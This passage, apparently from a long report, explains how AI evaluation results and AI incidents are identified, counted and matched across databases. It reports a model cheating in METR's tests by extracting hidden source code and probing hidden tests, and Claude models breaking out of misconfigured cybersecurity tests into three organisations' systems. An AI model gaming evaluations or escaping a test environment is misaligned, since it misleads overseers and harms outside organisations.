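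Fingerprints can also differ when they should match. Among the 25 most frequently tested models in the repository, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" has 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" has another 604. Hashing would give the two spellings different fingerprints. Adding a field for a new setting, such as reasoning effort, would also change every fingerprint computed afterwards.

Random identifiers avoid these problems, but somebody has to find the duplicates later. The repository's software warns contributors about likely duplicates, meaning results with the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator, but still accepts them. Batzner and colleagues plan to publish tools for finding the rest. Until then, a researcher who averages a model's scores may count one run several times. A score that five papers copied from the same leaderboard could also look like five independent confirmations.

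The contributor makes the UUID when creating the file, so it identifies a record of a run rather than the run itself, and two people who copy the same leaderboard entry will create two UUIDs for one run. It would be better if the evaluator generated the UUID at the start of the run and published it with the score, so that anyone who copied the score could copy the UUID too. A fingerprint could still be useful as a second field, to help a person find and check possible duplicates.

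### Five levels for one score

A run's identifier does not show which part of a test a score refers to. For this, Reuel and colleagues give each score in their Evaluation Cards a path with up to five levels. The broadest is the family, a group of related benchmarks such as the versions of MMLU. A composite is a collection of benchmarks that somebody publishes under one heading, and not every benchmark belongs to one. The benchmark is a single test with its own data and scoring method, a split is a part of that test, and the metric is the scoring rule. The full path behind GPT-5's 0.994 on MATH is:

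1. Family: MATH
2. Composite: Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models
3. Benchmark: MATH-500
4. Split: advanced mathematics
5. Metric: accuracy

Elsewhere, however, the paper gives Artificial Analysis' score for GPT-5 on MATH-500 as 98.9%. The higher figure may be for the split and the lower one for the whole benchmark, or the two may come from runs with different reasoning settings. The path alone isn't enough to tell which, because it identifies the test but not the run.

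Paths also help separate the results in a combined report. One record from HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford researchers, has six scores for GPT-4o. Five are for separate benchmarks, including 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The sixth, 0.634, is an average, which the software labels as a summary so that readers don't mistake it for another benchmark. The software also keeps HELM's own name for the MMLU-Pro metric, "COT correct", which refers to answers the model reached by reasoning step by step. Renaming it "accuracy" might have led readers to compare the score with one from a model that had to answer immediately. However, the levels are not applied quite consistently. The MMLU-Pro score's family is HELM rather than MMLU, so a search for the MMLU family could miss it.

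### How few results can be repeated

Reuel and colleagues also checked whether the records contain enough information for somebody else to repeat each test. They required only the temperature and the maximum answer length for an ordinary result, plus the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run for an agent's result. Even so, 48,698 of 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent's result included the plan or the limits.

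The repository had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the third parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' records had 0.0%.

The comparison is fairer than an overall average because it uses the same models and tests. But it measures only what contributors entered in the repository, and someone who copies a score from the main table of a system card may miss the settings in an appendix. A missing temperature may also be harmless, as some reasoning models don't let users choose one. Readers of these records almost never have the settings, though developers may have published them elsewhere.

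The remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable either, because the check for ordinary results does not require the prompt, the hardware or the random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices).

### Same test, different numbers

In 2023, researchers noticed that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, had two scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Three programs for running MMLU were in use: the original code from the test's creators at Berkeley, the version in HELM, and the EleutherAI Harness, which gave the lower score.

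The three programs could score the same model differently on the same question because they had different ways of deciding which answer it had chosen. Suppose that the correct answer is B, and that the model gives a probability of 40% to "The" as its next word, 25% to "B" and 10% to "A". The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters, so it would choose B and mark the answer correct. HELM required the model's actual output to be the letter, so it would mark the output "The" wrong. The EleutherAI Harness at that time ignored the letters and compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer, so it might choose any of the four.

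According to Analytics India Magazine, the choice of program even changed the ranking of the models. The magazine attributes the 63.7 to the original code, whereas Batzner and colleagues attribute it to HELM. Both may be right if the two programs gave almost the same score, but a field for the harness would have shown which program was used.

One remedy is for a single organisation to test every developer's models in the same way. Stanford CRFM tried this in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It gave every model the same five worked examples for each subject, and used the same prompts for every model except Claude. It also published all the prompts and answers so that readers could see exactly what each score measured.

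Sometimes the runs agree completely and only the arithmetic differs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. To calculate it, a program adds up the model's loss, or prediction error, over the whole text to get a total *L*. It then divides *L* by the text's length *N* and raises *e* to the result:

perplexity = *e*^(*L*/*N*)

The length can be measured in words or in tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes. A text usually has more tokens than words, so counting tokens gives a lower perplexity. Batzner and colleagues report that the same total loss for Llama 2 7B, another Meta model, gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. These figures imply that the text has about 1.28 tokens per word.

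Engineers often use perplexity to check whether quantisation has damaged a model. If they measured the original per token and the quantised copy per word, Llama 2's perplexity would appear to rise from 5.47 to 8.79 even if the copy were perfect. People can easily make this mistake when a record gives the metric only as "perplexity". But the total loss is the same in both cases, so anyone who knows the number of tokens and words can convert one figure into the other.

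Scores from different harnesses usually can't be converted like this. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve without training. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for all companies' models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing its context, the text available to it while it works. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats the Standard score as the one to compare with other models' scores.

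The first score is better for ranking models, and the second is better evidence of what Astra can do with good support. The two were published on the same day, but a reader who saw only the scores might think that Astra had improved by 37 points. The example also shows that the boundary between a deployed system and a harness is partly a matter of choice. Context management could belong to either. If one evaluator records it with the system and another with the harness, a program comparing their records may miss the difference.

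The effect of a harness on scores also varies between models. Batzner and colleagues compare two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with CORE-Agent, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. No single correction could therefore make scores from the two harnesses comparable.

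METR's (2026) estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon used the same model, tasks and harness, but the scoring rule alone made the results incomparable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts, not how long the agent can keep running. Sol often cheated during the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

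| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The figures for discarded attempts come from R&D World, which explains that excluding those attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

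The usual rule is defensible, because an agent that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the rule may underestimate Sol's ability, since Sol might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so another laboratory could use the same scoring rule and still get a different figure. In the Every Eval Ever format, one record could hold the three estimates as separate results if each result stated its scoring rule.

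### Risk levels are results too

Developers often summarise their safety tests as a risk level, such as "High". This is also a result, though it depends more on judgement than a test score does. The Every Eval Ever format can store such ratings as whole numbers with labels, for example 1 for Low, 2 for Medium and 3 for High, but each developer has its own scale.

The three best-known scales come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025). The table compares these versions' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the one in the table also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

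| Developer | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one from start to finish without human help |
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons | CB-2: the model significantly helps capable groups to make and use new weapons that could do far more damage |
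| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale | None |

High and CB-1 are close enough that a model that reaches one will probably reach the other, but they are not aliases. OpenAI, for instance, compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold differs more because it depends on expected harm, which includes how likely an attack is as well as whether the model could help with one.

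The names and numbers are a poor guide to how the thresholds compare. If a program stored High as 3 and CB-1 as 1, it would rank two similar findings far apart. Anthropic has also changed its own numbering, and its earlier policy had a threshold called CBRN-3, which was much like CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A reader who took the digits as a measure of danger would think a model had become safer when it moved from CBRN-3 to CB-1.

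The same word can also change meaning between versions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four levels, and under it the company rated its o1 model "Medium" for these weapons in 2024. Version 2 dropped that level. In the first version, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to make a known weapon. Version 2 omits this clause from its definition of Critical, so the same model might be only High. The definitions may soon change again. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

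A level needs its category as well as the right version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. In version 2, Critical for cybersecurity broadly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The rating does not cover whether Astra can help make a biological weapon.

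A level can also hide a lot of variation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed CB-2. A record with only "CB-2: no" would omit the first, more worrying conclusion.

Developers also differ in how sure they are when they assign a level. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without establishing that it met the threshold. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and in September it declared that Astra had reached that level. Google DeepMind also has an alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. Counting all of these as "reached" would overstate what the developers had found.

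A record of the Astra rating would therefore need to include OpenAI's name, the framework and its version, the category, the level, the date, and whether OpenAI had confirmed the level or assigned it as a precaution. It would also need to include the configuration that OpenAI assessed, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

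## Identifying an incident and recognising duplicate reports

An evaluator knows when a test begins and can give the run an identifier then. With an incident, the developer, the victim, a journalist and a regulator may each notice a different part, weeks apart, and each may open a separate record. They need a rule for what counts as one incident and a way to recognise when two records describe the same one.

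### Incidents, near misses and flaws

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI assistant to help fill prescriptions, and that the assistant sometimes confuses two drugs with similar names. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor have different words for what might follow:

| Term | Example | AIID's word | OECD's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The assistant tends to confuse the two drugs | Issue | Hazard |
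| Near miss | A nurse notices the wrong drug just before giving it to a patient | Incident | Hazard |
| Incident | A patient takes the wrong drug and falls ill | Incident | Incident |
| Variant | The same assistant makes the same mistake at another hospital, and another patient falls ill | Variant | Incident |
| Report of an incident | A newspaper writes about the first patient | Report | Article |

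*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines the AIID's terms. An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet happened or come to light. A variant is a further incident with the same system, the same causes and similar harms. The OECD's definitions, reproduced in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), require actual harm for an incident and class anything that could plausibly lead to an incident as a hazard. If a nurse catches an AI system's mistake before it harms a patient, the AIID would therefore record an incident and the OECD a hazard, so two analysts could correctly count the same events and get different incident totals.

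The AIID counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, that usually isn't a near miss. This is sensible because otherwise every safeguard that worked would add an incident to the database. But the guide also lets an "AI system" include human operators and workflows, so an editor could argue that a human check, such as a nurse's, was part of the system and that there was no near miss.

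The two vocabularies have not converged as planned. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and intended to align the AIID's issues with it. The October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

Reports need their own identifiers, because one incident can have many reports and one report can cover many incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s rules count a later lawsuit, correction or regulator's finding about an event as another report on the same incident. Its *Report 7690* is a single Wired article that the editors attached to three incidents. A link to a news story is therefore a poor substitute for an incident's identifier.

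### The AIID's proposed identifier

McGregor and colleagues also proposed an identifier that other databases could share. It has the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. An invented example for the second hospital would be "AIID:4120.2":

- "AIID" is the namespace, which shows who assigned the number.
- "4120" is the incident, in this case the mistake at the first hospital.
- "2" is the variant, the same mistake at the second hospital.

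"AIID:4120" on its own would mean the incident as first reported, so the database's existing numbers would still work. If California set up its own database, it could use "CA:4120" for an unrelated event without causing confusion. If it also recorded the first hospital's mistake as "CA:87", nothing in that identifier would show that it referred to the same incident as "AIID:4120", so somebody would have to publish an alias linking the two.

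One weakness is that the variant number depends on an editor's judgement. If investigators later found that the second hospital's mistake had a different cause, it would no longer be a variant and would need its own incident number, but people might already have cited "AIID:4120.2". The AIID has a partial remedy. When its editors merge two records, the retired number redirects to the one they kept, so old references still work.

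Nobody seems to have adopted the full identifier. McGregor and colleagues called it "planned" in a December 2022 blog post, which also described work on sharing data among countries, regulators and companies. In summer 2026 the AI Incident Database was still giving new incidents plain numbers such as 1628, and the October guide has numeric incident IDs with no namespace. The concept of a variant is still in use, though the guide lets editors create a separate incident when calling something a variant would hide an important difference in the people, place or response involved.

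### Why incidents are hard to count

By 2024 the AIID held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports, about four per incident. Paeth and colleagues searched this collection for cases that the database's rules handled badly.

Many harms repeat. If a chatbot has 10 million users a day and gives one user in a million a harmful answer, it causes ten incidents a day, and in 75 days would match the number of incidents in the AIID at that time. Variants were meant to make such cases easier to record, but an editor can only identify a variant if the reports describe the system and the cause, and reports of car crashes often lack those details. Counting incident numbers also gives every AIID record equal weight, whether it covers a regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents or an offensive translation that Facebook produced for a ceremony marking the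 King of Thailand's birthday.

Long campaigns cause the opposite problem, because one event may appear in two records. The AIID has entries for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Under the guide, editors may keep both records when the campaign and the single event are both useful to readers, but they should link the two. An analyst who ignored the link could count the deepfake twice.

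Dates can be uncertain even after years of investigation. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm first affected decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The guide tells editors to use the date of the event if possible, then the date of the first harm. If neither is available, they can use the date of a lawsuit, the first public report or, as a last resort, the publication of their main source. These dates may be months apart, but they all go into the same field.

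Better reporting can only partly resolve uncertainty about whether an AI system caused a harm. An investigator has to argue that the harm would not have happened without the system, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The evidence may also be gone, because the operator kept poor logs or somebody destroyed them. Some harms are visible only across a large group. For example, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify any one viewer whom this harmed.

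Paeth and colleagues don't think uncertainty should stop people from reporting. In one set of labels for AIID incidents, researchers mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential". The same marking would be useful for the date, model and victim, since a program comparing two records should give less weight to a guess.

### The OECD's form and its news monitor

A common form would make duplicates easier to find if everyone filled in the right fields. Perset and colleagues drew up such a form for the OECD. They chose 29 criteria from 88 candidates in four existing schemes, including the AIID. The criteria cover the incident, the harm, the people affected and the AI system, among other things.

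Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, country, developer, and system name and version are optional. This makes it easier for a member of the public to file a report, but the mandatory criteria leave out most of the facts that would show whether two reports concern the same event. The form also has no field for the incident's number in another database. National authorities can make more criteria mandatory, and the date and developer would be good first choices.

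Security incidents need more fields. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents*, a blog post that gives its authors' own views, notes that the form doesn't ask how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness or how many people know about it. The post suggests an extension for such cases.

The OECD's monitor builds its entries from news articles rather than submitted forms. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models identify which groups describe an AI incident or hazard, and write a title, a summary and other details from three leading articles. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. A language model checks whether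 the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor adds a new entry.

This allows the OECD to cover far more news than a few editors could read. The main weakness is that the system collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, which seems to have happened with three break-ins by Anthropic's models. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) dates from 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the same break-ins but appeared on 1 September, after Anthropic had described its response. AIID editors would normally have added the September news to the existing records.

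The two entries differ even in their basic categories. The July entry lists harm to human rights and reputation, while the September entry replaces human rights with economic or property harm. The September entry also gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were playing the attacker. A program that compared only these fields might well classify the entries as different incidents.

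### Counting the misconfigured tests

The same break-ins show how much a total depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and entered the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside contractor, provided the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access on.

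| What to count | Total | What the total is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1 | Knowing which companies need to respond |
| Victims | 3 | Knowing whom to notify and help |
| Test scenarios | 3 | Deciding which tests to examine |
| Test runs | 6 | Estimating how often models do this |
| Shared causes | 1 | Checking whether the fault has gone |

Anthropic refers to three incidents, as does the AIID, which numbered them 1627 to 1629. The OECD's July entry treats them as one. Both totals are correct, but adding up the two OECD entries would give an incorrect total of two.

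Even the number of victims depends on how "victim" is defined. In one incident the model's code ran on 15 outside systems, but Anthropic counts only the security company whose other infrastructure the model then entered. Counting the owner of every affected system would give 17 victims, if each system had a different owner.

The AIID put four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 into one record because they affected the same organisation. The other two incidents involved Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The three incidents had a common cause and broadly similar harms, so they could be variants if "the same system" means the Claude family, but not if it means the named version, because each involved a different model. A database therefore has to decide how it identifies models before it can apply its rule for variants.

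The total also rose from three incidents to four in September, when Anthropic disclosed one from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the January test had the same fault as the others, there is still one shared cause; otherwise there are two causes. A published total should therefore have a date, since an August article that gives three incidents was accurate when published.

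Suppose a second developer had used the same faulty environment, and its model had also broken into a company. There would still be only one fault to fix, and the contractor would be in the best position to fix it. But the number of developers would rise to two, so a reader might think two laboratories had made separate mistakes.

It would be best to give each break-in its own identifier and link it to a separate identifier for the misconfiguration, recorded as a flaw. Storing the developer, victim and test in separate fields would then let readers calculate whichever total they needed. If a database stores only one combined entry, readers can recover the separate events only by going back to the sources.

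### Estimating whether two records match

AIID editors look for duplicates by searching for names, places and distinctive phrases. This works for a database with a few thousand records, but comparing several large databases by hand would take too long. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave a general method for estimating whether two records refer to the same person or thing.

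The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records really match, which is usually below 1 because people make mistakes. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees when the records don't match. Dividing *m* by *u* gives a likelihood ratio, which shows how strongly agreement on that field points to a match.

Suppose that a regulator and a public database each have a record of an AI incident, and that the records agree on three fields. The probabilities here are invented:

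| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |
| Developer | 0.95 | 0.3 | 3.17 |
| Victim | 0.8 | 0.005 | 160 |

A matching developer name is weak evidence that two records describe the same incident, because a few companies account for a large share of incidents. A matching victim name is much stronger evidence, because few victims appear in more than one incident.

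The calculation also needs prior odds, meaning the odds of a match before anyone looks at the fields. If one pair matches for every 10,000 that don't, the prior odds are 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios gives the new odds:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 45 × 3.17 × 160 ≈ 2.28

Odds of 2.28 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.28 ÷ 3.28, or about 70%. So even though all three fields agree, there is about a 30% chance that the records describe different incidents.

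If the regulator withholds the victim's name, the ratio of 160 no longer applies, and the odds of a match fall to about 0.014, a probability of about 1.4%. This is a realistic problem, because Anthropic did not name the three organisations its models broke into.

When a field disagrees, its ratio is (1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*), which counts against a match. If the developer and victim agree but the dates differ, the date's ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.1, and the probability of a match is about 0.5%. This could be badly wrong for the Anthropic break-ins, because the AIID dates incident 1628 to 30 July, the day of the disclosure, but the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. If a victim filed a record with the true date, the two dates would disagree even though the records matched. Separate fields for when an event happened and when it became public would fix this, as long as each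 is compared only with the same field in the other record.

The result also depends heavily on the prior odds. If they were 1 in 1,600, which might suit a smaller database, the same three agreements would give a probability of about 93%. People who publish a match should therefore also publish the prior odds and the ratios, so that others can redo the calculation with their own values.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each field provides independent evidence, and the fields in incident records are often related. When a developer announces several separate incidents at once, their records will share a date and a developer. The three Anthropic incidents also share a contractor and a cause. A program that counted each match as independent evidence could easily merge the three into one.

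Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs for deciding whether a pair of records matches. Pairs that score above the higher one are matches, pairs below the lower one are not, and a person reviews those in between. For any chosen rates of false matches and missed matches, their rule leaves as few pairs as possible for review. Similarly, under the AIID's guide, editors should keep the report and ask for a review in unclear cases rather than guess.

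The right cut-offs for matching reports depend on which mistake is worse. A missed duplicate inflates the total, but someone can merge the records later. A false match can remove a real incident from the list. For safety records, it seems better to merge reports automatically only when the match is strong, or to link likely duplicates without merging them.

### How well this works for drug safety

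Drug regulators have used such methods for years. When a patient has a bad reaction to a medicine, the doctor, the patient and the manufacturer may all report it. Many of these reports end up in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs. The reports don't include patients' names, so the centre has the same difficulty as an AI database does when a victim is anonymous.

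The matching program vigiMatch compares details such as the drugs, reactions, dates, age, sex and country. It gives more weight to agreement on something rare, so two reports that name the same unusual drug are more likely to match than two that name paracetamol. *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*, a 2007 paper by Niklas Norén and colleagues, found that the program was better at ranking possible duplicates than at deciding which pairs were duplicates. When a report had a known duplicate, the program ranked that duplicate first 94.7% of the time. It identified 63% of the true duplicate pairs (recall), and 71% of the pairs it flagged were correct (precision).

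vigiMatch's precision also varies greatly between countries. In *Performance of Probabilistic Method to Detect Duplicate Individual Case Safety Reports* (2014), Philip Tregunno and colleagues describe what national drug-safety centres found when they checked the pairs it had flagged. In Britain 86% were confirmed or likely duplicates, compared with 64% in Denmark and 33% in Spain. The program was still useful in Spain, where 89% of the confirmed duplicates were new to the national centre. Fewer than 10% of the flagged pairs in each country were completely unrelated. Most of the other mistakes were related reports about different cases, and a program would be likely to make the same mistake with Anthropic's three break-ins.

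A newer version learns from labelled examples and has separate models for medicines and vaccines. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports for Drugs and Vaccines* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports precision of 92% for vaccines and 54% for medicines, compared with 41% for an older method. After almost two decades of work, nearly half of the pairs flagged by the medicine model are still not duplicates. Recall was 80% to 85% for vaccines but ranged from 40% to 86% for medicines, depending on the test set.

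There seems to be no comparable test on AI incidents. The OECD doesn't give an error rate for its grouping, and its two entries for the Anthropic break-ins are only one example of a failure. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the nearest published work, used a language model to sort AIID incidents by type of risk and rate the harm. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, so matching records on severity calls for care. These checks don't show how well a language model would recognise duplicates.

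A test would not be hard to set up, because the AIID's editors have already assigned thousands of reports to incidents by hand. A researcher could hide those assignments, have a program group the reports again, and measure its precision and recall. The test would need to include closely related incidents, such as numbers 1627 to 1629, because unrelated incidents alone would make it too easy.

AI databases would start at a disadvantage. Drug reports use standard codes for medicines and reactions, and there are tens of millions of them, including many known duplicates that can be used to estimate *m* and *u*. AI incident reports are mostly news stories, which often name the model imprecisely or not at all. But there are still few enough AI incidents for a person to check every plausible duplicate. A program that only ranked likely duplicates, as vigiMatch did so well in 2007, would save editors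 a lot of searching.

### Comparing names without revealing them

In the invented example, knowing the victim's name raised the probability of a match from 1.4% to 70%, but a regulator may have no right to share it. Publishing a hash of the name would not protect it, because company names are easy to guess. A secret salt would stop outsiders from checking guesses against the hash, but the two organisations would need the same salt to compare their hashes, and each could then work out the other's names by guessing.

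Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods that let two organisations find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. One of the simplest versions works like this:

1. The regulator and the database write each victim's name in the same standard form, for instance as a company registration number, and turn it into a number *h* with an agreed hash function.
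2. The regulator picks a secret number *a* and sends *h*<sup>*a*</sup> for each victim. The database picks its own secret number *b* and sends *h*<sup>*b*</sup> for each of its victims. They do these calculations in a special number system, in which nobody knows a practical way to work backwards.
3. Each raises the numbers it has received to the power of its own secret. Both lists now contain values of the form *h*<sup>*ab*</sup>, because the order of the two secrets makes no difference.
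4. They compare the lists. Two values are equal only if the victims are the same.

In the example, the probability rises from 1.4% to 70% if the victim matches, just as it would if the regulator had shared the name, and falls to about 0.3% if the victim doesn't match.

Methods of this kind are already in use elsewhere. Google, for example, has used one to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords. No AI incident database appears to use such methods yet.

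Private set intersection finds only exact matches, so a spelling mistake or the name of a subsidiary would hide a true one. One organisation could also add a hundred guessed companies to its list and learn which of them appear in the other's confidential records. To make this harder, the organisations could limit the number of entries and require each to come from an incident already on file. Even an honest match tells the database's operator that the regulator has a record about that victim. If the law forbids the regulator from disclosing that, the method doesn't help.

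## Linking records without a central store

People only have to estimate whether two records match when the records share no identifier. Much of that work would be unnecessary if the first organisation to record an incident gave it an identifier and everyone else quoted it. One office could assign all the identifiers, but many organisations would have to use it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) lists, by rough count, more than 100 bodies that keep relevant data, including about 23 in incident reporting, 16 in threat intelligence and 7 that deal specifically with AI or algorithmic incidents. These organisations need a way to assign identifiers independently without ever choosing the same one.

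### Four ways to avoid collisions

A collision happens when two different things get the same identifier. The most familiar way to prevent collisions is a delegated namespace, which works like country codes in phone numbers. A registry gives each organisation its own prefix, and the organisation then assigns numbers under that prefix without asking anybody. The registry needs to keep only a list of prefixes.

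Numbering records in order can unintentionally reveal how many there are. Suppose a regulator numbers its confidential filings this way, and "CA:2026-14" becomes public in March and "CA:2026-61" in June. An outsider can work out that the regulator received 47 more filings after the first. Assigning the numbers in random order would prevent this.

Random UUIDs don't even need a list of prefixes. The usual kind has 122 random bits, so there are about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. If people generate *n* of them, the probability that any two are the same is about *n*² ÷ (2 × 2¹²²), or about 1 in 10¹⁹ for a billion UUIDs. This assumes that the software picks the bits properly at random. Some other kinds of UUID include their creation time, which may be unwelcome in a confidential record.

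Web addresses can also serve as identifiers, because only one owner controls a domain name at a time. The AI Incident Database already gives each incident a permanent address for citations. A reader can open the address, which isn't possible with a UUID alone. But addresses stop working when somebody reorganises a site or stops paying for the domain, and a new owner could put something else there. The site's operator can also see who is looking things up, so a regulator might reveal an investigation by opening a developer's record.

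The last method is to hash the record itself, as one would hash a model's weights. Correcting a date in the record would change its hash, so the hash identifies one version of the record rather than the incident. The organisations must also agree on field order and date format, or two records with the same content will have different hashes.

| Method | Who can assign one | Does it survive edits? | Can a reader look it up? | What it reveals |
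|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated namespace | Any organisation with a prefix | Yes | Yes, if a directory lists where each organisation publishes | Who assigned it, and often the year and the number of records |
| Random UUID | Anyone | Yes | Only through an index | Nothing |
| Web address | Anyone who controls a domain name | Yes, if the owner keeps the address | Yes, while the page is online | Who controls the domain |
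| Hash of the content | Anyone with the file | No | Only through an index | Nothing directly, but it lets people check guesses about the content |

A record could combine these methods by having a namespaced identifier that never changes, a web address where readers can find the latest version, and a hash for each version, so that a report can cite the exact version its author read.

All four methods prevent two incidents from getting the same identifier, but one incident can still get several, and somebody then has to link them.

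### CVE and its funding scare

Software security has the longest experience with shared identifiers. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has assigned identifiers such as CVE-2023-40224 to publicly known software flaws since 1999. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme, but several hundred numbering authorities now assign the identifiers. Most are software companies that number flaws in their own products.

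CVE lets separate authorities assign identifiers, but they all draw numbers from the same pool, so an identifier such as "CVE-2023-40224" doesn't show which authority assigned it. A central service has to reserve numbers for each authority, and the authorities then publish their records in one shared list. Security teams can therefore quote a single number for most flaws, but everybody depends on one programme.

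The US government's contract with MITRE was due to expire on 16 April 2025, and a letter from MITRE warning of a break in service became public the day before. If the contract had lapsed, numbering authorities could have kept using the numbers they had already reserved until those ran out. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by 11 months at the last minute. CyberScoop reports that the near lapse exposed the programme's reliance on one source of funding and prompted others to develop competing models.

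Some members of CVE's board announced a nonprofit foundation to host the programme more independently. In May the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a vulnerability database that it had already been building. CVE continued to operate, and in June 2026, more than a year after the scare, *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) still called CVE's centrally coordinated model "essential".

### GCVE's independent authorities

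The Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) is a more decentralised alternative. CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, leads it. GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025) presents the system as a complement to CVE rather than a replacement. The announcement is dated 16 April, the day MITRE's contract was due to end.

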